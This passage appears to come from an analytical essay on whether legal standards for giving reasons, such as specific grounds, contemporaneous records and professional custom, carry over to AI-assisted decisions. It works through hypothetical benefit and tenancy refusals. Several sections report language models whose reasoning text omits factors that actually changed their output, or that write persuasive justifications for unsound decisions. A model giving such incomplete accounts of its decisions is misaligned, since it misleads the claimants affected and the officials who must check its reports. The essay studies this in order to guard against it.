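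Italy's highest administrative court reached a similar position in 2019, after an education ministry algorithm had sent newly hired teachers to posts in distant provinces. The judges held that people must be able to know the rule the algorithm applied, and that a technical formula must come with an explanation that translates it into the legal rule behind it. This is essential for an agency, because a court can't decide whether a rule is lawful until the rule is stated in words. A private landlord has much more freedom to choose its criteria, so an explanation of Mr Lind's score doesn't have to show that the criteria were good.

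### What Mr Lind's notice must say

The table applies each law to his refusal, assuming that the company is large enough for California's rules and calculated the score itself.

| Law | When he gets an explanation | Must it give the score of 82? | Must it mention the late payments? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colorado's statute | Within 30 days, without asking | No | No, but he can ask for the types and sources of data |
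| Colorado's August draft | Within 30 days, without asking | Yes | Yes, though "rental history" might have been enough |
| California's rules | Partly before the decision, the rest on request | Yes, on request | Probably, as part of how the software processed his data |
| GDPR | On request, normally within a month | Yes, because the score is his personal data | Yes, because he must learn which data the company used and how |
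| AI Act, Article 86 | On request, if the system is high-risk | Probably | Probably, as a main element of the decision |

A letter that contained only what Colorado's statute lists might read:

> We have refused your application to rent Flat 12. Our software scored it, and we refused it automatically because your score was above our limit. You have a right to correct wrong information about you and, where commercially reasonable, to have a person reconsider our decision. You can do either, or find out which software and what types and sources of data we used, through the link below.

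A letter that gave him the substance of what the other laws require, without waiting for him to ask, would be only a little longer:

> We have refused your application to rent Flat 12. Our software put your risk of missing rent at 82 out of 100. We automatically refuse anyone above 70, and nobody reviewed your application. Your score was high mainly because your last landlord, Oak Lettings, reported two late payments to us and because you have had three addresses in the past five years. Without the late payments, you would have scored 55. You can use the link below to correct this information, ask for a person to reconsider your application, or find out more about the software.

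Mr Lind knows that he always paid on time, so he would see the mistake as soon as he read the second letter. With the first letter, he would have to ask for the sources of the data, find out that they included Oak Lettings, and then request his records to see what Oak Lettings had reported. None of these laws requires the company to keep the flat free in the meantime.

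## Standards that carry over to AI explanations

A legal standard for reasons may stop working when a model helps to make the decision. Whether it still works depends on what the standard is for, what conditions it needs to serve that purpose, and whether an AI system meets them. For example, the argument that juries should be allowed to withhold their reasons so that jurors can speak frankly does not apply to a model, because a model does not need that protection.

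Doshi-Velez and colleagues start from the position that an AI system should be able to explain a decision wherever the law would require a person to. Officials could use software to avoid giving reasons if the rule were weaker, while a stricter rule would make developers spend money on explanations that the law does not require from people. A decision is equally important whether a person or an AI system makes it, but people and AI systems differ in how easily they can explain their decisions, so the position needs checking against each standard.

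Suppose Ms Hale's council now gives each benefit claim to a language model before an official decides. Her file contains an electricity bill in the name of her brother Adam Reid, a record in which his employer gives her flat as his address, an expired tenancy agreement, and her risk score of 87. The model recommends refusing the claim because she has an undeclared partner, and the official agrees.

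### Specific grounds

Specific reasons show people what to dispute or correct, but only if particular facts lie behind the decision and somebody can name them. "Our software found you ineligible" and "your score was 87" would fit many claimants. But the model based its recommendation on particular documents, and the council can name those. In the comment Contestability published on Colorado's rules, Thornhill contrasts "employment information" with a usable reason: the employer required twelve months of relevant experience, and its records showed four.

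A model's output may depend on hundreds of small influences, none of which would make a sensible reason. This makes it hard for a private company to explain a score, though FinRegLab's tests suggest that good tools can often find the main inputs. The same difficulty is a poor excuse for a council, because regulations set the conditions for housing benefit. If the council cannot name facts showing that Ms Hale fails one of those conditions, it has no lawful ground for refusing her.

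Even a specific and true reason can mislead. Arunkumar V (2026), in *Right Reason, Wrong Advice*, gave 20 language models the rules and facts behind refused requests, including claims for US food assistance, student aid and public housing, and asked them to explain the refusals. One family had assets above the $100,000 limit for public housing and also owned a suitable home. Either fact alone disqualified the family, but one model mentioned only the assets. If the family had brought its assets under the limit and reapplied, it would have been refused again because of the home.

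This was common when several rules independently blocked a request. Of the explanations that stated at least one correct reason in full, 37% would have left the person still refused no matter how they changed the facts mentioned. The leading commercial models avoided the problem in 92–99% of such cases, but in only 84% on average when there were four or more separate reasons. Most of the weaker models improved considerably when instructed to give every rule behind the refusal. Asking a second model whether the reasons were correct helped little, but a strong model could spot the failure when asked whether acting on them would work.

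Mr Osei's loan notice had the opposite fault, because it did not tell him that fixing either problem would be enough. Ms Hale must fix both of hers, because the council will not pay without a current tenancy agreement. Arunkumar V recommends naming every reason, or at least saying that more than one applies.

### Factors the system actually used

Credit law requires lenders to name the factors they actually considered, so that applicants don't waste effort on the wrong ones. This works only if someone can identify those factors without taking the decision-maker's word for it. In this respect, an AI system suits the standard better than a person does, because the council can rerun a model with one fact changed, which nobody can do with an official's deliberations. The hint experiments showed that a model's reasoning text can omit something that changed the answer, so reading that text is not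 enough.

*Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) looks for such omissions, as those experiments did, by changing one factor at a time. In Ms Hale's case, the tester should look at the model's finding about a partner, because the expired agreement would lead to a refusal anyway. Suppose the council runs the model 100 times on each version of her file and gets these results:

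| Version of the file | Runs in which the model found a partner |
|---|---|
| Original | 96 |
| Different layout, same facts | 95 |
| Without the risk score | 71 |
| Without the bill and the employer's record | 4 |

The finding depends mostly on the two documents about Mr Reid but also on the score, so the model's reasoning text is incomplete if it mentions only the documents.

*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) objects to tests of this kind because even removing a comma can change a model's output. The second row of the table addresses this objection. Changing the layout altered the total by 1, while removing the score altered it by 25, far too much to attribute to sensitivity to trivial edits.

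Changing one fact at a time is also hard, because facts are connected. If the tester removed the bill but left the employer's record, the model could still infer that Mr Reid lived in the flat. *LIBERTy* (Toker, Calderon and colleagues, 2026) builds test cases in which changing one fact also changes the facts that depend on it. Removing both the bill and the employer's record is a cruder way to do this.

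*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) provides some evidence in favour of models' own explanations. It finds that they help an observer predict what the model will do with a similar question. This is a good reason to read the reasoning text. But even if explanations help on average, the one in Ms Hale's case can still leave out the score.

Once the council knows that the score influenced the decision, it could disclose this in the letter. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) offers another option, which is to remove from the input whatever the explanation does not give as a reason and ask the model again, so that the decision fits the explanation. That is better here, because a risk score is not evidence that anyone has a partner. Without the score, the model still usually concludes that there is a partner, but the official should know that it does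 so in only 71 of 100 runs.

### Reasons and records from the day of the decision

Courts are wary of late reasons because a decision-maker who knows the challenge can invent a better case. They can apply the same caution to a model's explanations only if they have a record from the time of the decision. Doshi-Velez and colleagues point out that people usually remember enough to explain themselves later, whereas an AI system keeps only what its designers chose to store. The council must therefore arrange in advance to keep a record of the documents the model received, its instructions, version and full output.

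Keeping the file and running the model again may not be enough if Ms Hale appeals, because the model may give a different answer. In *Street-Level AI*, Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues (2025) gave language models real assessments of homeless households in St. Louis, asked which of two households should have priority, and built full rankings from the answers. The rankings differed between runs of the same model, between models, and from the official scoring systems. To keep the data confidential, the researchers used only models they could run on their own computers, and current models may be more consistent. But the supplier may have replaced the council's model by the time of an appeal. If the council asked the new model why the old one had recommended refusal, the answer would be a clear case of an after-the-fact reason.

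Storing all this takes up space and increases the risk to privacy. For benefit claims the difference is small, because the council has to keep Ms Hale's documents for a possible appeal anyway. It could delete the rest of the record once the time for a challenge has passed.

The official also needs to record her view of the evidence before she opens the model's recommendation, so that a tribunal can later see whether she had her own grounds or just deferred to the model.

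### An answer from the council

Officials in Canada must grapple with a person's central arguments. This requirement is meant to ensure that someone considers them, so the answer has to come from somebody who can change the result. A language model can generate a plausible reply to anything Ms Hale writes, but it has no authority to pay her. The standard carries over to AI explanations if the council has the duty to give the answer. A model may help draft it, provided that an official has considered her point.

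Someone affected by a decision needs enough information to make a good objection. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) distinguishes contesting a past decision from learning how to get a better one next time. Someone who suspects racial discrimination needs to know whether the result would have been different if they had been of another race, and an institution that chooses what to disclose can leave that out.

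A duty to disclose every fact of this kind would quickly become impractical. Huang and Grote give the example of a model that would have accepted a rejected applicant only if they had been both white and a man. Changing either characteristic alone would not reveal this, so someone has to test all 2ⁿ − 1 combinations of n characteristics, which is 7 for three and 1,023 for ten. Huang and Grote would instead let people ask the model a limited number of their own questions, with help from a case worker.

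For factual errors, they suggest the much simpler step of showing people the record and asking whether it is correct. If the council had sent Ms Hale the words "Adam Reid, partner, lives at this address" before deciding, she could have corrected them at once.

*Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (Freiesleben, Meding and König, 2026) argues that standard explanation tools show at most that a model makes mistakes about people similar to the person objecting. It identifies three stronger grounds for overturning a decision: the data were wrong, the system never considered some important evidence, or equally good models disagree about the case. Ms Hale has the first two grounds, because Mr Reid is not her partner and the file did not include the tenancy agreement for his new home.

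*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) collects 168 legal disputes about algorithmic decisions. Among those that had ended, challengers who obtained some evidence about the system succeeded in 101 of 109 cases, and those who obtained none succeeded in 1 of 11. As Stewart acknowledges, this pattern almost certainly reflects which cases reach court, and one person classified all of them. The figures are therefore weak evidence that access to a system would help a typical claimant, though it is hard to see how Ms Hale could disprove a finding without knowing what it was based on.

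Testing a model with altered facts is the closest substitute for questioning a human decision-maker under oath, which lawyers can sometimes do. This is a reply to some critics who call the test a double standard because nobody has a right to test a human official that way. The burden on the council is also limited, since it would have to answer only the people who object, and only on their main points.

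### What people should know before relying on the system

A patient receives material information before choosing a treatment, so this standard assumes that the recipient has a choice. Ms Hale cannot choose whether the council uses a model. The official is in the patient's position in this respect, because she can choose whether to follow the model's recommendation.

Before opening the recommendation, the official should therefore learn whatever a reasonable person in her job would consider significant. That clearly includes the result of 71 runs out of 100, and it would also include the number of similar refusals that tribunals have overturned and the known weaknesses of such models. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026) describes a study with a large Canadian child welfare agency, in which language models could not correctly identify the case notes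 relevant to a family's goals, especially in complex cases. An official who knew this would be more likely to read a long file herself.

Ms Hale can at least choose what to send with her claim. If the form told her that software would compare the names on her bills with those on the form, she could attach a note about her brother. Some notice to claimants is therefore useful even if they can't opt out.

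People may ignore warnings, as they skim long consent forms. The council could reduce this risk by showing the official one or two facts about the file she is handling and linking to the full test results. Mansi, Karusala and Riedl (2025), in *Legally-Informed Explainable AI*, likewise argue that decision-makers, the people affected and their lawyers need different information. Ms Hale probably would not want the results of all 400 runs, but her lawyer might.

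In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) showed legal experts several standard types of AI explanation for a credit decision. The experts found them hard to understand and lacking in information, and tended to judge them by whether they would help people exercise their rights. The study was small, with nine questionnaires and six interviews. But if legal experts struggle with these explanations, the council should not simply paste one into a letter to a claimant.

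### The letter and the record

If the council followed all five standards and still made the mistake about Mr Reid, its letter might read:

> We have refused your claim for housing benefit for two reasons. Either would be enough, so you need to resolve both. First, we believe you live with a partner, Adam Reid, and that your joint income is above the limit. Your electricity bill of 2 September is in his name, and his employer gives your flat as his address. You told us you live alone, but we have seen nothing that explains these records. Second, your tenancy agreement ended on 31 August, and we need a current one. A language model recommended refusing your claim. Ruth Ellery, a benefits officer, examined the evidence herself and made the decision. We checked your claim closely because an automated system gave it a high risk score. We do not treat that score as evidence, and we did not give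 it to the language model. If we are wrong about Mr Reid, please tell us and send any evidence you have, such as a tenancy agreement for his own home. An officer will reply to the points you raise. You can ask for our records of this decision, ask us to run the software again with corrected facts, or appeal to an independent tribunal.

Behind the letter, the council would keep a record like this:

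| Item | Contents |
|---|---|
| Input | Every document as the model received it, and a note that the council had removed the score |
| Model | Name, version, settings and instructions |
| Output | The full recommendation and reasoning text |
| Tests | The four versions of the file and the result of each run |
| Information for the officer | The figure of 71 out of 100 and the number of similar refusals that tribunals have overturned |
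| Officer's notes, 10:12 | "Reid on bill and at same address with employer. Claimant says she lives alone. No explanation on file." |
| Recommendation opened | 10:20 |
| Decision | Refused at 10:31 |

Ms Hale can see from the letter that the council has mistaken her brother for a partner, and that she needs to renew her tenancy agreement as well as correct the mistake. The record also lets a tribunal ask why Ms Ellery did not telephone Ms Hale at 10:12, when Ms Ellery's own notes show that something needed explaining.

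### Whether existing duties are enough

An ordinary duty to give reasons would have required much of what this letter says. Some legal scholars conclude that automated public decisions need no special standard. Galetta (2023), for example, argues that AI systems can be made to comply with the EU's general principles of good administration. The law has never required officials to describe the activity in their brains. A complete account of a model's calculations would be just as useless to Ms Hale, because it would not connect the facts of her case to the rules on housing benefit. Applying one standard to all decisions also keeps the council responsible, whatever tools it used.

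This view is persuasive about the grounds of refusal but not about the software. A council could satisfy an ordinary duty to give reasons with a well-written letter that a model generated after the decision. The comparison with brains is also incomplete, because nobody can find out what Ms Ellery would have decided without seeing the score, but the council can run the equivalent test on its model in minutes.

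Supporters of the existing standard have proposed a safeguard in which a person and a model each draft a decision, and a senior official chooses the more convincing draft without knowing who wrote which. This would catch clumsy drafts, but it would do little to catch a persuasive draft that rests on the wrong factors, because language models are good at writing convincingly.

Fink and Finck take a middle position on EU law in *Reasoned A(I)dministration*. They consider the duty to give reasons a useful starting point but say it leaves several questions unclear. They found that neither the data protection rules for EU institutions nor the AI Act, then still a draft, resolved these questions. The European Ombudsman has since urged the European Commission to ensure that every AI system supporting its decisions allows it to give reasons, even if the Act does not class the system as high-risk.

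Ms Hale's case supports the middle position. Existing law largely settles what the council must tell her about its grounds, but it does not clearly require the council to test the model or keep a record of the model's inputs. Huang and Grote leave open how much cost such safeguards justify. A council could keep the cost down by running the tests only on refusals, since people who receive the benefit have little reason to contest the decision.

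## Standards that do not carry over to AI explanations

The standards that Ms Hale's council followed work at least as well for a model as for an official. Other standards depend on facts about people, or about the professions and offices they work in, and may fail where those facts do not hold.

### The presumption of good faith

American courts presume that officials act in good faith, and *Morgan* and *Overton Park* largely prevent challengers from questioning them about their thinking.

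The main grounds for this restraint, respect for another branch of government and allowance for mixed motives, do not apply to the language model that recommended refusing Ms Hale's claim. It can be run again on an altered file without embarrassing anyone. In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021) mention another possible ground, the right to privacy, which machines do not have. "Good faith" also has no clear meaning for a model. In the hint experiments, models' explanations omitted hints that had changed their answers, although nobody had planned a deception. A rule that required proof of bad faith would therefore leave most such omissions hidden.

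A court could keep the presumption for Ms Ellery, the official who decided the claim, and drop it for the model. Ms Hale could then ask for the model's inputs and for a test on altered facts without first showing evidence of wrongdoing. This would reveal what Ms Ellery read, which courts usually expect to see anyway, but not what she thought. The prompt is a harder case because if she had typed "find a reason to refuse", it would expose her motive as clearly as a private note would. It should probably still be open to inspection whenever the model supplied the reasons, because it helped produce them.

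### Good writing as evidence of good reasoning

A well-written letter is evidence of sound reasoning only while bad decisions are hard to defend in writing. A simple calculation shows how much of that evidence a model can destroy. Suppose 80 of every 100 refusals are sound:

| Who writes the letters | Sound refusals with a convincing letter | Unsound refusals with a convincing letter | Share of convincing letters that defend a sound refusal |
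|---|---|---|---|
| Officials | 72 of 80 | 6 of 20 | 92% |
| A language model | 80 of 80 | 20 of 20 | 80% |

A convincing letter from an official raises the chance that the refusal is sound from 80% to 92%, while an equally convincing letter from the model leaves it at 80%.

Real models may not be quite this persuasive, but Wasserman Rozen and colleagues cite a 2023 study that found GPT-4 remarkably good at giving coherent explanations even when its output was wrong or nonsensical, and later models write better than GPT-4 did.

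*What's in the Box?* (Olsen, Slosser and colleagues, 2019) describes an "administrative Turing test", a blind comparison of human and algorithmic decisions. However, a model can pass this test just by writing well.

A better check is to give the model the same file with the opposite result and ask for another letter. If the letter approving Ms Hale's claim is as convincing as the refusal, a tribunal should ignore how convincing the letters are and examine the electricity bill and the employer's record for itself.

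### Professional custom

British courts defer to responsible medical opinion on which treatments are reasonable, as *McCulloch* confirmed. They can do this because doctors share the same training, evidence from many trials, and long experience of what happens to patients. A software supplier might want the same deference, and call data scientists to testify that they use the same explanation tool.

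AI explanation had no comparable settled practice when Chung and colleagues surveyed the field in 2024. They found many explanation methods, none clearly better than the rest, and reported that each can fail in several ways that developers have to check for in every new application. They also complained that companies were selling half-finished products to meet new laws. A lender could easily find experts who use LIME, for example, even though it performed poorly in FinRegLab's tests.

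Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, distinguish two kinds of audit. An accreditation audit checks whether a person or system has the right qualifications, while a performance audit checks whether they do the work properly. For sensitive decisions such as parole, they would require both. Instead of deferring to custom, a court assessing an explanation tool could ask how often it had found the important inputs in this particular model, and how much better it did than picking inputs at random. Enough such results might lead to a custom worth deferring to.

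### About four reasons

The guidance that more than four reasons are unlikely to help a refused borrower partly reflects how much a reader can take in. Zerilli and colleagues cite research suggesting that people cannot handle more than three or four relationships at a time, and this applies equally to people refused by a model.

But a short list is also supposed to cover most of what went wrong. That was realistic for Ms Reyes's scorecard, which had five factors. A model with 2,000 inputs has 1,999,000 pairs of inputs that might interact (2,000 × 1,999 ÷ 2), and larger combinations might interact too.

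Günther and Kasirzadeh describe an extreme case, a neural network that looks for dogs in pictures using 1,200 inputs, each the colour of one pixel. Inside the network, the inputs might combine into a quantity such as

x₁⁷ × (1 ÷ x₂³) × x₄ × ∛x₅

Nobody can describe in ordinary words how an image network uses each pixel. Making a particular pixel blue might change the answer for one picture but not for the next, so a true statement about that pixel would not help anyone predict what the network will do. Lending decisions are easier to explain, because inputs such as a missed payment have names.

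A list of true reasons can still explain very little of a decision. Suppose a borrower scores 40 points above a lender's risk limit, and an attribution method gives the four largest inputs 4, 3, 3 and 2 points. These total 12 of the 40 points, so a borrower who corrected all four would probably still be refused, and the lender should say so in the notice. Grouping related inputs may also help. If 300 of the inputs record late payments in different ways, "late payments" might account for 30 points. If no short list of groups covers most of the gap, the lender cannot honestly name principal reasons and should use a simpler model.

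### Proving that better reasons would have mattered

A patient who sues over a missing warning must usually prove that the warning would have changed their decision, and someone who challenges a British planning decision must show that the poor reasons did real harm. The patient can testify about what they would have decided, but Ms Hale cannot testify about what the council's model would have recommended if it had been given the fact that Mr Reid was her brother. To find out, she would need the council's record of the decision and someone who knew how to rerun the model with that fact added.

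The council has, or should have, both the record and the model. It can add the missing fact to the record, run the model 100 times and count the results. Hindsight may distort a patient's testimony, but it does not distort these results, because the model has no information about the dispute. The council should therefore bear the burden of proof. If it has lost the record or replaced the model, the tribunal should presume that the missing fact would have mattered.

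In 2022, the European Commission proposed something similar for people seeking compensation for harm done by AI, in the AI Liability Directive, which it later withdrew. According to Chung and colleagues, courts would under some conditions have presumed that a fault in a high-risk system caused the harm, unless the defendant showed that the claimant could reasonably obtain the evidence and expertise to prove it. For other systems, courts would have presumed this only if they thought it excessively difficult to prove.

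If the model's recommendation changed from refusal to payment in most reruns, a tribunal could reasonably infer that Ms Ellery would have looked at the case again, though the reruns would not settle what she would have done.

### The double-standard objection

Several of these replacements require more of a model than the law requires of an official. Zerilli and colleagues think this is usually unjustified. They support a right to an explanation of automated decisions, but argue that many proposals require too much because the people who make them overestimate how well humans explain themselves.

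People often decide on hunches and first impressions, then sincerely give reasons that had little to do with the decision. Zerilli and colleagues quote a researcher who thinks a well-groomed applicant has a better chance with a human credit checker than an unshaven one. Judges' reasons have similar gaps. Appeal courts rarely overturn a trial judge's view of whether a witness was honest, so that part of the reasoning goes largely untested.

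Society asks people only for *practical reasons*, the beliefs and aims that justify an action, not for an account of their brains. Zerilli and colleagues conclude that explanations of AI decisions should likewise cover which factors counted and how much, or what would have changed the result, and that nobody should treat an account of the system's internal workings as the ideal explanation.

They also worry that a higher standard could leave people with worse decisions, made by humans who explain themselves no better. In 2018, for example, a House of Lords committee suggested delaying AI systems that could not fully explain decisions with a substantial effect on someone's life. It also suggested letting regulators require more transparent systems in some fields, even if they were less accurate.

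Zerilli and colleagues allow exceptions. They think the standard should rise with the stakes, whether a person or an AI decides. They also think a double standard would probably be justified for AI that is much more accurate and less discriminatory than people, since regulation should then push it to perform as well as it can. That exception may cover far more systems now than in 2018.

### How well people know their own reasons

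The classic evidence is Nisbett and Wilson's *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one study, 52 passers-by chose the best of four identical pairs of stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and when asked whether it had affected their choice, nearly all said it had not.

In another study, 81 students memorised pairs of words and then answered questions such as "name a detergent". Learning pairs like "ocean–moon", which was expected to prompt the answer "Tide", raised the frequency of the expected answers from 10% to 20%. When asked why they had said "Tide", students said, for example, that their mother used it.

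Nisbett and Wilson also describe a 1931 experiment in which people had to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. The experimenter casually set one swinging, and within about 45 seconds most of those who had been stuck tied a weight to a cord and used it as a pendulum. Fewer than a third mentioned his hint, even after persistent questions. Everyone who had first seen a useless hint credited that one instead.

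Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people mostly explain their choices by guessing at plausible causes. The guess is right when the true cause is both noticeable and plausible. They admit choosing situations in which they expected people to be wrong, though their own predictions about what would influence people were no more accurate than their subjects' reports.

Later work is more favorable to human self-knowledge. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the stocking study tested whether people know what caused their decision process, which is different from being aware of the process itself. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) asked people to make 100 choices between homes that differed in nine features, such as size and traffic, and then to report how much weight they had given each feature. The researchers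 worked out the actual weights from the choices. The average correlation between reported and actual weights was 0.80 in one study and 0.86 in another, where 1 is a perfect match. It was 0.57 for choices between films. Decision scientists had predicted 0.44 for the homes.

The participants were also more accurate than observers who saw all their choices and earned money for guessing the weights correctly. But only 35–47% of the participants correctly identified the whole method they had used to turn the weights into a choice, compared with about 17% expected from guessing.

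The two sets of results are compatible. Morris and colleagues gave people a list of relevant features and told them to notice how they were choosing, while Nisbett and Wilson tested influences that nobody would think of. An official who weighs an electricity bill against a claimant's statement can probably report fairly well how much each counted, but she is much less likely to know whether the claimant's accent affected her decision. The evidence therefore does not fully support the claim that people are as opaque as machines, though the claim is right about some of the influences that matter most in discrimination cases.

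People may also think human decisions are easier to understand than they are. Emma Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, reports that Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues attribute the demand for transparent algorithms partly to this mistake.

### Scale, testing and responsibility

One reply to the double-standard objection is that a single model can decide far more cases than a single official. Zerilli and colleagues answer that a supreme court's rulings bind a whole country, and that higher stakes justify a higher standard for people too. Their answer concedes much of this point, since a model that scores hundreds of thousands of benefit claims would have to meet the higher standard.

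It also leaves out how errors spread. If Ms Hale asks for a reconsideration, a second official may not share the first one's prejudices, but the same model will probably repeat its mistake. Hill adds in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics* that human opacity is at least familiar. People's hidden processes evolved slowly and are fairly similar from person to person, whereas AI systems change quickly and differ in their data and goals. They might discriminate in ways that nobody knows to look for. Hill's argument is weaker for a model that a council has tested for years, but it is a good reason to test new ones.

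The reply based on testing is stronger, because the council can rerun its model but can't do the same with Ms Ellery's judgment. Günther and Kasirzadeh argue that if decisions should be as transparent as is feasible at a reasonable cost, and algorithmic decisions can feasibly be made more transparent than human ones, the default standard for algorithms should be higher.

They give the example of the Lion Air crash, which killed 189 people. A control system on the Boeing 737 Max pushed the aircraft's nose down because a faulty sensor sent it the wrong angle. An explanation in terms of practical reasons would be that the system "believed" the aircraft was climbing too steeply. Engineers needed to know that the design relied heavily on one sensor, because they could change that. Such details are useful to whoever maintains the council's model, though not to Ms Hale.

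The third reply concerns responsibility. An official who errs risks dismissal or disgrace, and a model does not. Zerilli and colleagues answer that people need these threats only because their motives can lead them astray, and machines have no such motives. But a model can be wrong without any bad motive, and somebody still needs a reason to find and correct the error. Günther and Kasirzadeh assign that duty to the people who design algorithms, who have much more control over algorithms than over other people's minds.

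Responsibility also affects the value of an explanation. Peters (2022) argues in *Explainable AI lacks regulative reasons* that people often regulate their later conduct to fit the reasons they give. If Ms Ellery writes that a bill in another adult's name is not enough to prove a partnership, she may feel bound to treat the next claimant the same way, even if the reason was partly a rationalisation when she wrote it. Peters finds no such self-regulation in the systems that explain AI decisions. A council could create a substitute by adding its past reasons to the model's instructions and testing whether the model follows them in later cases.

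The double-standard objection is therefore convincing against a demand for a model's full inner workings, which few claimants could use and nobody demands of officials. It is much weaker against a demand for records and reruns. This requires more of the council's model than of Ms Ellery, but only because the council can provide them with little effort.

### Whether a responsible person can fill the gaps

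In *The Case Against Explainability*, Wasserman Rozen and colleagues go further than most critics. They argue that reasons serve four functions in law, and that explanations of AI decisions for the people affected fail at three of them and serve the fourth so well that they are dangerous. An obvious reply is that a responsible person can supply whatever the machine lacks. A Verfassungsblog post defending the ordinary human standard points out that people can question the agency in ordinary language, however it reached the decision. How well this reply works depends on the function.

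**Better decisions.** Having to give reasons can discipline people, but Wasserman Rozen and colleagues argue that it cannot discipline an algorithm, which feels no pressure from peers or appeal courts and makes no use of an explanation generated after the decision. This needs some qualification for current language models, because steps written before the answer can improve it, as with the thirteen payslips. But those steps improved the arithmetic without adding the caution of someone who expects to be held to account. Ms Ellery can supply that caution if she forms her own view before she opens the recommendation, but if she only signs it, the decision is made without that caution.

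**Due process.** People need reasons in order to contest a decision. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues say that explanation tools produce clues for experts, such as charts of which inputs mattered, and that most people could not use them. They add that a company and the person it refuses are often adversaries, so the company has an incentive to choose an ambiguous or misleading explanation. A responsible person can help most with due process. Ms Ellery can translate a chart into a sentence about an electricity bill, and she can state the rule on joint income, which no chart contains. But she cannot learn from the file why the scoring model gave Ms Hale a score of 87. She depends on the tools for that, and an outside examiner may have to check them.

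**Respect for people.** Giving reasons treats someone as a person who is owed an answer, and it expresses the decision-maker's own judgment. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues doubt that a machine can do either, but leave the philosophical question open. The law does not need to settle it if an official reads what Ms Hale wrote and replies. This takes time, and agencies often buy software to save that time. Software refused Mr Lind the flat before anyone had read his application, so a person could show him this respect only in a later review.

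**Authority.** Reasons make people more willing to accept a decision, and AI explanations may have this effect even when they give no real reason. In a 1978 experiment that Zerilli and colleagues describe, people queuing for a photocopier were more willing to let someone go first if the person added "because I have to make copies", although this was no reason to let them go first. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues cite a later study that found a similar effect with empty justifications from computers. They also describe a shift in research from making systems transparent to making users trust them.

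Naming a responsible person may make this last problem worse. A letter with Ruth Ellery's name on it is more persuasive than one from a machine, whether or not she has checked anything. The council could reduce the risk by having her state in the letter which documents she read herself, so that Ms Hale can see whether Ms Hale's documents were among them.
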